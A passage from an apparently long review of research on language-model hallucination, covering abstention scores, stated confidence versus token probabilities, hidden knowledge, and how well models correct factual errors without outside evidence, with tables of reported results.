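In November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26% according to the paper, though the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives both 26% and 28%. Haiku abstained more than any other model, and its accuracy was only 16%.

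The top scores are much higher in the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two editions are not directly comparable, because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, but that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how some models divided their answers:

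| Model and edition | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 fits Yona and colleagues' account. It answers far more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 48% for the older model. Its higher index comes from its greater accuracy. Similarly, among models with public parameters in 2025, larger ones were more accurate but didn't have consistently lower hallucination rates.

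Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to fit into that account. Suppose it would get 68% right if it had to answer every question, the same as the most accurate model in the new edition. By abstaining, it would then have withheld about 14% of its right answers and been wrong on only 5% of questions. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, even a model with an AUROC of 0.85 had to withhold twice that share for a similar result. But if Carbon could get 80% right when forced to answer, it would have withheld 27%, close to the share in the simulation. A direct test would require every model to answer every question, then count the right answers that it withholds when it can abstain.

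A low hallucination rate alone is weaker evidence that a model recognises what it does not know. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in v1.1, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the index, so its index score is at most 46. It therefore got no more than about 48% of the questions right and gave a partial answer or none to at least roughly half. Its low rate could mean that it is very good at avoiding errors or that it abstains very readily.

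The designers chose the questions partly because leading models found them hard, so hallucination rates on everyday questions could be quite different from these figures.

### Does stated confidence help?

Mason and Anand report that stated confidence is worse than chance at detecting fabrications. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. Confidence was moderate on common facts, lower on questions about the future or private matters, and highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, so a wrong answer usually had a higher stated confidence than a right one.

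They attribute this to training that rewards fluent, confident text. A model can smoothly invent details of a non-existent syndrome, whereas recalling an obscure fact may involve several competing possibilities. They describe the same inversion in base models and instruction-tuned models.

Kumaran and colleagues found a weak signal in the expected direction. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

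| | Mason and Anand | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral; 4 to 8 billion parameters in the main experiment | GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Questions | Common facts, odd but true facts, inventions, and questions nobody can answer | 1,000 factual questions with four options, one of them right |
| Request for confidence | A direct question about how confident the model is | A choice of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain" |
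| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.53 to 0.60 |

The choice of questions may explain much of the gap. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is always among the options, so the model never has to invent a name or a date. Mason and Anand included questions that assume something false, where any answer that accepts the assumption is a fabrication. Their confidence scores therefore partly reflect differences between kinds of question. Model size may also matter, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. Kumaran and colleagues gave the same questions and prompt to models of very different sizes. Qwen 80B (0.60) did better than the much larger DeepSeek 671B (0.56), but these models also come from different families.

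There is also little evidence for the inversion. Mason and Anand don't give a table of results for the stated-confidence test or say whether it used the 200 questions from their main experiment. Distrusting a model's most confident answers would be a useful strategy if the inversion were reliable, but it would do slightly worse than guessing with the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, cites some studies that found signs of genuine self-monitoring and others that found models far from giving useful confidence judgements. Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which models that reason before answering expressed their confidence better, although such models may also hallucinate more.

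#### Token probabilities as an alternative

Token probabilities did better than stated confidence in both experiments. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75 on the test questions. GPT-4o's value was 0.75 in the table, but the main text reports 0.90, which comes from a separate set of questions used to adjust its calibration. Such a large gap is surprising because both sets came from the same benchmark.

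Mason and Anand used the entropy of each token in a response to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.757. That task is easier than finding the wrong answers to answerable questions. They then simulated a reviewer who could check 30% of the responses and replace any fabrication with an abstention. Choosing the responses to check by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, but choosing them by length alone raised it to 87.6%.

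Entropy also failed on citations. The models wrote invented references with lower entropy than real ones, perhaps because a plausible author and year are easy to produce. Mason and Anand contradict themselves about other fabrications, saying in one place that they have low entropy and in another that they have high entropy. Anyone designing a system that uses entropy to choose which drafts to check would need to know which description applies.

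They also prove that a model given only the question can't always be honest. For example, if asked "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?", the model should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model that behaves the same way in both cases must fail in one of them. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the model would be the same whether or not the study exists. Real training text would usually differ between the two cases, so a model can learn some evidence about which one it is in. The proof applies best to studies so obscure that the training text would be the same either way.

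### Do models act on their confidence?

A model may contain information about its own uncertainty without using it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o uses this information. They first made it choose one of four answers to each question, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The less confident it was in the first round, the more often it abstained in the second. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant documents.

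The results also show that such abstention can greatly reduce the number of correct answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. It gave 63% fewer wrong answers but also 53% fewer right ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o may have abstained more than it would in ordinary use.

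To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's confidence by changing its internal activity. They averaged that activity over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and separately over 25 where this preference was slight. They then pushed the activity along the difference between the two averages. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without any push, 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence and 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence.

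This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the ordinary sense. The researchers built the direction from the difference between answering and abstaining, so pushing along it should change the abstention rate almost by construction. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the direction at least doesn't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

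In another test, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o responded to the instruction but was very cautious. When the required level was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and picked the one that produced the most abstention. A model's failure to abstain can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on missing information.

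Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers. The researchers suggest that each measure captures part of a richer internal state. But a probe of that state in Gemma predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the AUROC for token probabilities. The model's confidence influenced whether it abstained, but the researchers found no sign that it had access to a more accurate signal.

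### Hidden knowledge

Other experiments suggest that models contain more factual information than they express. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), pairs correct and incorrect candidate answers to a question and measures a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. This amounts to an AUROC for a single question. To measure external knowledge, the researchers rank the answers by the probabilities the model gives them. To measure internal knowledge, they rank them using a probe of the model's internal activity. When the internal score is higher, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

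Suppose a model is tested on the year a theatre opened, with the correct year and nine wrong ones as candidates. If the model gives the correct year a higher probability than six of the wrong ones, its external score is 0.67. If a probe ranks the correct year above all nine, the internal score is 1, even though the model would probably write a wrong year.

Across three models with public parameters, internal scores were on average 40% higher than external ones. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every alternative, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

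This probe measured something different from the one that gave a weak result in Gemma, so the two findings need not conflict. Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's activity just before it answered to try to predict whether the answer would be right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues scored one candidate answer at a time, so their probe could compare a correct answer with incorrect ones even if the model would never have suggested the correct one. Yona and colleagues doubt that any such signal covers the whole range of obscure facts, and a probe that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

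Hidden knowledge also limits what a second attempt can achieve. A model that almost never writes the correct year is unlikely to produce it when asked again, although it may still favour that year when it appears in a list of options.

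## Checking and replacing an answer from memory

A model can need much less knowledge to notice that a draft answer is wrong than to produce the right one. Suppose a model has read that Adam Kalai was born in the autumn but has never read the date. It has enough information to reject a draft that says 3 July, but about 90 autumn dates remain, so any date it offers instead has roughly a 1% chance of being right.

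When a language model corrects an answer from memory, it can make up the replacement. The model correctly identifies the draft as wrong, is then instructed to give the correct answer, and writes a plausible date. This looks like a successful correction to the user because the model did find an error.

Models that are better at detecting their errors aren't always better at correcting them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures the two abilities separately and reports that Claude detected only 10% of its errors while GPT-3.5 detected 82%, although both corrected errors more often than DeepSeek did.

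### Recall and recognition

Psychologists distinguish recall (producing something from memory) from recognition (judging something already in view). A person who can't name the capital of Australia may still be sure that it isn't Sydney, and may pick Canberra from a list. Several research groups have applied this distinction to language models as an analogy, without claiming that models remember the way people do.

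In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't recall. In one of their examples, a model may name the Boardwalk club when completing a sentence about where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the article's text up to that fact, then asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task, and as known only if the model also passed four ordinary questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed.

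The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was in the original direction and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice questions this disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. The models could therefore recognise answers that they couldn't produce, although multiple choice also lets a model find the answer by ruling out the other options. *Inside-Out* found the same kind of gap between how models rank answers and what they write.

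In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested how much help a model needs to recall an answer. They supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model write the rest. Across 16 models with public parameters, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token.

A first token also narrows the options. Anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore took questions where the correct first token wasn't among the model's leading candidates, and compared that token with a wrong one that was about as probable and fitted the same type of answer. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, which is weak evidence that they recognized the correct answer.

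Finding the correct answer was rarely enough, because the model also had to choose it over wrong ones. When Llama-3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions. Using the model's own confidence to choose among them helped little, because the model usually continued its original wrong opening more confidently than the correct one. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing well will require evidence from outside the model. When a model corrects itself unaided, nobody supplies the right answer or its first letter, so the model has to recall the answer itself.

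### What happens to wrong drafts during a check

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, followed thousands of answers through detection and replacement. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It had three phases:

1. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning, then chose one of ten confidence levels.
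2. A new prompt showed the model the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model could reply only "Y" or "N".
3. A third prompt showed the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked, "What do you believe is the correct answer to this question?"

The model always chose the most probable next token, so luck in sampling couldn't make a second answer better. The third prompt didn't mention the option of saying "I don't know".

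Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model approved 98% of its correct drafts, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed the answer in 97% of the wrong drafts it flagged and 27% of the wrong drafts it approved. In both groups, only about a third of the changed answers became correct.

The paper's counts show how these rates combine. The model gave 1,764 wrong drafts and flagged 540 of them. It changed 528 of the flagged drafts and about 328 of the others, or 856 in all. The last two rows below assume that exactly a third of the changes succeeded:

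| Outcome for the wrong drafts (arithmetic from the paper's counts) | Answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer kept | 908 | 13% |
| Answer changed | 856 | 12% |
| Changed to the right answer | about 285 | 4% |
| Changed to another wrong answer | about 571 | 8% |

For every wrong answer the model corrected, it replaced about two other wrong answers with new wrong ones. These replacements made up nearly two-fifths of the errors left at the end.

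Correction still helped overall. The number of repairs is close to the net gain of about 267 right answers, so the check can have made only a few dozen of the roughly 5,460 right drafts wrong. With 75.5% of drafts right, correction breaks even when the share of wrong drafts it repairs is 3.1 times the share of right drafts it spoils. Here those shares were about 16% and less than 1%. Because the model seldom rejected a draft, most errors remained, but nearly all the right answers were kept too.

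#### When the model already has the answer

A second experiment shows that replacement works much better when the model has the fact. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o invent wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and asked Gemma to check these instead of its own answers. When Gemma changed one, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. It had answered most of these questions correctly on its first attempt, so it could usually recall the right answer again. Gemma's own errors come mostly from questions where recall had already failed, so changing them succeeds much less often.

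#### The same test on a smaller model

Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on 3,500 questions rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. It flagged about half of its wrong drafts, compared with under a third for Gemma, but only 27.4% of the wrong answers it changed became right. These rates imply that it changed a wrong answer on 21% of all questions and gave a new wrong one on 15%, nearly twice Gemma's share. Qwen's higher detection rate explains only part of this difference, because Qwen also made more errors to begin with. But a model that detects more of its errors will also fabricate more replacements unless it can recall the right answers or decline to answer.

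#### How far the results go

The experiment doesn't show that reviewing the draft caused the improvement. Gemma wrote its drafts without reasoning, but its second answers often included some. It might have improved as much by answering afresh with the same opportunity to reason, without seeing the draft or verdict.

The long second answers were also harder to grade. GPT-4o's grades agreed with exact text matching in 83.8% of cases, compared with 93.2% for the drafts. Some second answers hedged, so the 8% may include a few tentative suggestions along with firm new claims. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the questions cover general knowledge, which a model is more likely to recall than details about a small-town theatre.

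### Can a model tell which corrections will succeed?

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to explain how a model can reject an answer that it has just chosen over all others. If its only measure of confidence were the probability it used to select the answer, it could never rate another answer higher. They propose that the model evaluates the completed answer a second time, through a partly separate process that resembles recognition.

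The two overt signals, token probabilities and stated confidence, fit this idea. They predicted about equally well whether a draft was right, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74 respectively. Among the wrong drafts, stated confidence also predicted which ones the model would flag (0.74), but token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48).

The researchers looked for this evaluation in the model's activity at the line break straight after the answer in the checking prompt. A language model processes a prompt in order, so its activity at this point can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instruction to verify, which comes later. A probe of this activity predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986 across all drafts and 0.958 across the wrong ones, so the model had largely formed its judgement before it reached the instruction.

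Predicting a successful repair was much harder. Among the 856 wrong drafts that the model changed, the probe separated successful changes from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.614. The model's stated confidence (0.524) and the strength of its verdict (0.531) were barely better than guessing (0.5), and a combination of the overt signals scored 0.475. A user therefore can't tell a repair from a fabricated replacement by how sure the model seemed that the draft was wrong.

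The researchers take the probe's result as evidence that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error, but the effect is small. A control that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted whether second answers were right with a score of 0.585. The control may have covered a different set of answers, but its score is close enough to the probe's to leave some doubt about what the probe detected. The signal also appeared in Qwen, where the probe scored 0.679 and the overt signals scored 0.575, and it was stronger in a sentence-classification task.

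#### Testing whether the signal matters

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened in the network. They measured detection with a quantity called d′:

d′ = *z*(share of right drafts approved) − *z*(share of wrong drafts approved)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the model approves right and wrong drafts equally often, and higher values mean it tells them apart better.

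In 1,000 trials with Gemma, researchers replaced the input for each answer token with an average taken from other questions. The model could no longer tell which answer it was checking, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activity at one position in one of the network's 62 layers. Restoring the activity at the line break in layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring it at nearby positions had no effect, even though a probe could read the same verdict there.

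Erasing only the activity at the line break had no effect. Erasing only the activity at the last word of the answer badly disrupted detection in the earlier layers, and erasing both disrupted it more in the middle layers than erasing the last word's activity alone. The evaluation signal therefore seems to exist in both places, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other. Qwen showed the same pattern.

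These interventions are good evidence that the signal helps the model detect errors. They didn't test whether the signal helps the model find the right answer, so the probe is the only evidence for the claim about correctable errors.

### How the draft biases the check

A model that checks its draft usually has the draft in its input. Training teaches models to continue a text consistently, so a mistake in the draft can make the model more likely to repeat it.

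Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 can justify a wrong answer with a claim they recognise as false when asked about it separately. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. GPT-4 had the knowledge to reject its explanation, but it had already answered "no" and produced a false factorisation to support that answer.

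"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a list of flights connected two cities, and the third whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working out the answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

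The researchers then took the false claims from the explanations and asked about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised an average of 67% of its claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called these claims snowballed hallucinations, because an early mistake had led to others that the model would otherwise have avoided. In one case GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it answered that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

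ChatGPT recognised 97% of its invented flights as false, but only 37% of its false factorisations. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would do well, and the results don't show how often the models would have rejected true claims.

Asking the models to think step by step, which delays their commitment to an answer, cut ChatGPT's error rate to 9% and GPT-4's to 4%. But in 55 of its 58 remaining errors, GPT-4 built on a claim that it could separately reject. Many current models reason before they answer, so the original error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The same problem can still arise when a model corrects a draft, because it has already committed to what the draft says.

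#### Errors in a model's own words

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models corrected an error more readily when it came from a user or another outside source than when the identical error appeared in their own output. It calls this failure a blind spot. Summarising the results, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 models with public parameters. The rate was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

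Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%. "Wait" adds no information about the subject, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct many of these errors. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the failure to training text that rarely shows a writer correcting a mistake. The benchmark covers factual errors, but much of the evidence comes from arithmetic and other reasoning problems. In those problems, the question contains everything the model needs. The rates cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one.

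Tsui's comparison is more convincing evidence of this bias than the experiment with invented answers, because it keeps the error the same and changes only where it comes from. In the experiment with invented answers, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers on that set of questions, 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers and 2% of the unrelated ones. But Gemma's own errors were on questions it found difficult, while GPT-4o's answers covered easy questions too, so Gemma could have been less able to judge its own errors without being biased towards them.

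### Checking without sight of the draft

If seeing the draft encourages a model to repeat its errors, one remedy is to hide the draft during the check. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a method that does this. Chain-of-Verification has four steps, all of which use the same model without any documents:

1. The model writes a draft.
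2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a revision based on the draft and the new answers.

For example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes the check question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago", and leaves her out of the revision.

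The versions of the method differ mainly in the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the check questions in one prompt, which also contains the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a second prompt that contains only the questions. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, without the draft or the answers to the other questions. In the factor+revise version, the model answers the questions as in the factored version, then separately compares each answer with the draft before writing the revision.

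#### Why separate questions help

When Llama 65B, a model from 2023, was asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right. When it answered a separate check question about each name, it was right about 70% of the time. So a model can do poorly at listing people who meet a condition and still be fairly good at testing whether a particular person meets it. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much accuracy the check adds, because the tasks are different.

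The difference between recall and recognition may explain this. Text about a politician usually gives the person's name first and then the birthplace. A request for politicians born in New York reverses that order, which Calderon and colleagues found harder. The check question restores the usual order and supplies a name, so the model no longer has to recall one.

The wording of the check also matters. On a harder set of list questions, the factored version reached a precision (the share of listed names that were right) of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the claim to the model, whereas "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" makes it recall the place. Kumaran and colleagues used the less favourable yes/no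 format in their experiment, showing Gemma the draft and allowing only "Y" or "N".

#### What the method removed and what it added

Hiding the draft improved results on every task. On the birthplace lists, precision rose from 17% without a check to 29% with the joint version and 36% with the two-step version. The two-step version reduced wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced right names from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small.

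For biographies, they reported the share of facts that another model judged to be supported by retrieved documents. Multiplying that share by the average number of facts gives a rough count of right and wrong facts in each biography:

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography | Right (calculated) | Wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
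| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version cut the number of wrong facts by about half and lost few right ones. Most of that improvement must come from removing errors, since the number of right facts didn't rise. The model only has to detect a false statement to remove it, so the method can work even when the model has nothing better to replace it with. In a biography the model can drop a doubtful sentence, but when a question asks for a single date, removing the date leaves no answer.

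In the table, hiding the draft by moving from the joint to the factored version added 2.9 percentage points, while the explicit comparison added another 7.7. A model that produces a good check answer may still fail to use it unless a separate step identifies the contradiction.

Chain-of-Verification sometimes added correct answers too. On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, the factored version raised the share of correct answers that the model found from 38% to 46%. The separate questions apparently helped the model recall facts that the draft had missed.

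### Facts that the model lacks in every context

Separate questions can bring out a fact that the model has stored but failed to recall, but not one it never learned. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own capabilities limit how much Chain-of-Verification can improve its answers. In their biography test, Chain-of-Verification did better than PerplexityAI, which used search, on common facts, but PerplexityAI remained more accurate on very rare ones.

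Hiding the draft also doesn't help when the model has firmly learned a falsehood, because the check answer repeats the falsehood and wrongly confirms the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this problem in engineering, where answers often depend on specialised information that changes over time.

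If the model doesn't know when the small-town theatre opened, it may wrongly write 1931 in its draft and then answer 1928 when it checks the date. The disagreement is useful because it suggests that 1931 was a guess. But 1928 is a guess too, and coming from a check doesn't make it more reliable. The model can remove the false statement by dropping the year, but if it substitutes 1928, the revision still contains a made-up date.

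Reasoning before answering also helps less when a model has not encoded the fact. Calderon and colleagues report that models from the Gemini and GPT-5 families used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was only 5% to 20%. Some of those successes may come from good inferences or lucky guesses, and others may come from encoded facts that the test for encoding missed.

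How often a model has no knowledge of a fact depends on the subject. The leading models had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in that test, so for well-documented subjects a second attempt has a real chance of finding the answer. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the result is weak evidence about less documented subjects.

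## Measured effects of correction without outside evidence

Early experiments suggested that a language model could improve almost any answer by criticising it. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, commented on it, and rewrote it using the comments, for up to four rounds. Worked examples in the prompts showed the model how to make specific comments, such as that a formula could replace the loop in a slow piece of code. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

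Most of these tasks measured the quality of writing or code. In the dialogue task, evaluators chose between the draft and the revision. GPT-4's gain of 49 points is the difference between how often they preferred the revision (74.6%) and the draft (25.4%). A reply can become more engaging without adding new facts, so this result is weak evidence of whether revision made the replies more accurate.

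Maths was the only one of the seven tasks in which each question had one right answer, and self-correction improved maths scores by at most 0.2 points. For 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its complaints were about wrong answers, it approved about three-quarters of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. None of the tasks tested whether a model could recall a missing fact.

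### How answer keys produced early gains

Researchers had reported large gains from other early methods on questions with definite answers, including about 15 points on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the use of an answer key. After each attempt, a program checked the model's answer against the key and stopped if it was right, so the model reconsidered only its wrong answers.

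Huang and colleagues ran the same tests with and without the answer key. The third test was HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory.

| Model and test | Draft accuracy | With the answer key | Unaided: round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1%, 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1%, 41.8% |
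| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25%, 25% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5%, 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5%, 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 49%, 43% |

With the answer key, the harm rate is zero by design, so accuracy can only rise or stay the same. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that picked at random among the untried options would correct half of the wrong drafts in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

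When GPT-3.5 corrected its answers without the answer key, its score on CommonSenseQA fell by about half in one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its answers through two rounds. The answers it changed went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

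The HotpotQA results are the most relevant to missing knowledge. Even when GPT-3.5 retried only the answers that the key marked wrong, it repaired just 3 of 74, or 4%. It repaired about 35% of its errors on GSM8K, where each problem contains the information needed to solve it. This difference would be expected if many of the HotpotQA errors came from facts that GPT-3.5 couldn't recall. The pattern is less clear for GPT-4, which repaired 10 of its 51 HotpotQA errors, about the same share as on CommonSenseQA. The HotpotQA test also had only 100 questions, and the grading required an exact match with the reference answer.

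### What a fair test requires

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for testing whether a model can correct itself unaided. The same model must write the draft and the revision, using the same information for both. The draft must be the best the model can produce, and the procedure can't depend on anything a real user would lack, such as an answer key. To claim that correction is better than other ways of getting a good answer, researchers must compare it with strong alternatives as well as with the draft.

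*Self-Refine*'s success came partly from including instructions in the feedback prompt that were missing from the first prompt. In one of its tasks, the model had to write a sentence that included up to 30 given concepts. Using the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt to the first prompt, the draft scored 81.8%, and correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

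Comparisons between self-correction and other methods need to account for the number of model calls. One round of comment and revision takes three calls. Self-consistency could instead use those calls to answer the question three times and return the most common answer. On GSM8K, this method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised each other's answers reached only 83.0% with nine responses. However, voting returns the right answer only if the model already gives that answer more often than any other.

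Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves, except on tasks that the model can break into separately checkable parts, such as the lists of names in Chain-of-Verification. Correction also worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, or when developers had fine-tuned it for correction on a large amount of data.

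### Prompts that presume an error

Some of the harm comes from how the correction request is worded. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a CommonSenseQA question about where you can find a snake in tall grass. The model correctly answered "field". When asked to find problems with its answer, it responded that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked only whether "field" was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

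Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. The first set asked the model to find problems, the second asked it to check whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided both words. On average, the first set lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 73.8% to 62.1%. The third set raised the accuracy of all four models by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

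Liu and colleagues conclude that models have an inherent ability to correct themselves. The average gains they report are statistically significant but small in practice. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions. Neutrally worded prompts mostly kept self-correction from lowering accuracy.

In one much larger result, GPT-3.5's score rose from 31% to 47% on 100 HotpotQA questions. This gain isn't clear evidence that the model recalled facts better from memory. GPT-4's drafts scored 88% on this version of the test but 49% on the version by Huang and colleagues, possibly because the models received different material or the answers were graded differently.

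The experiment also suggests that some of the apparent benefit of correction comes from reasoning. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning, it scored 75.35%. A correction step that put the reasons before the verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score the model got when it reasoned in its first answer. When the verdict came first, correction lowered accuracy to 74.77%. This resembles the snowballed hallucinations that followed an early "yes" or "no".

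Huang and colleagues tested a neutrally worded instruction, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." Llama-2 70B's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 64.0% to 24.0% after one round. GPT-4-Turbo lost at most 2.5 points in any round with the same instruction.
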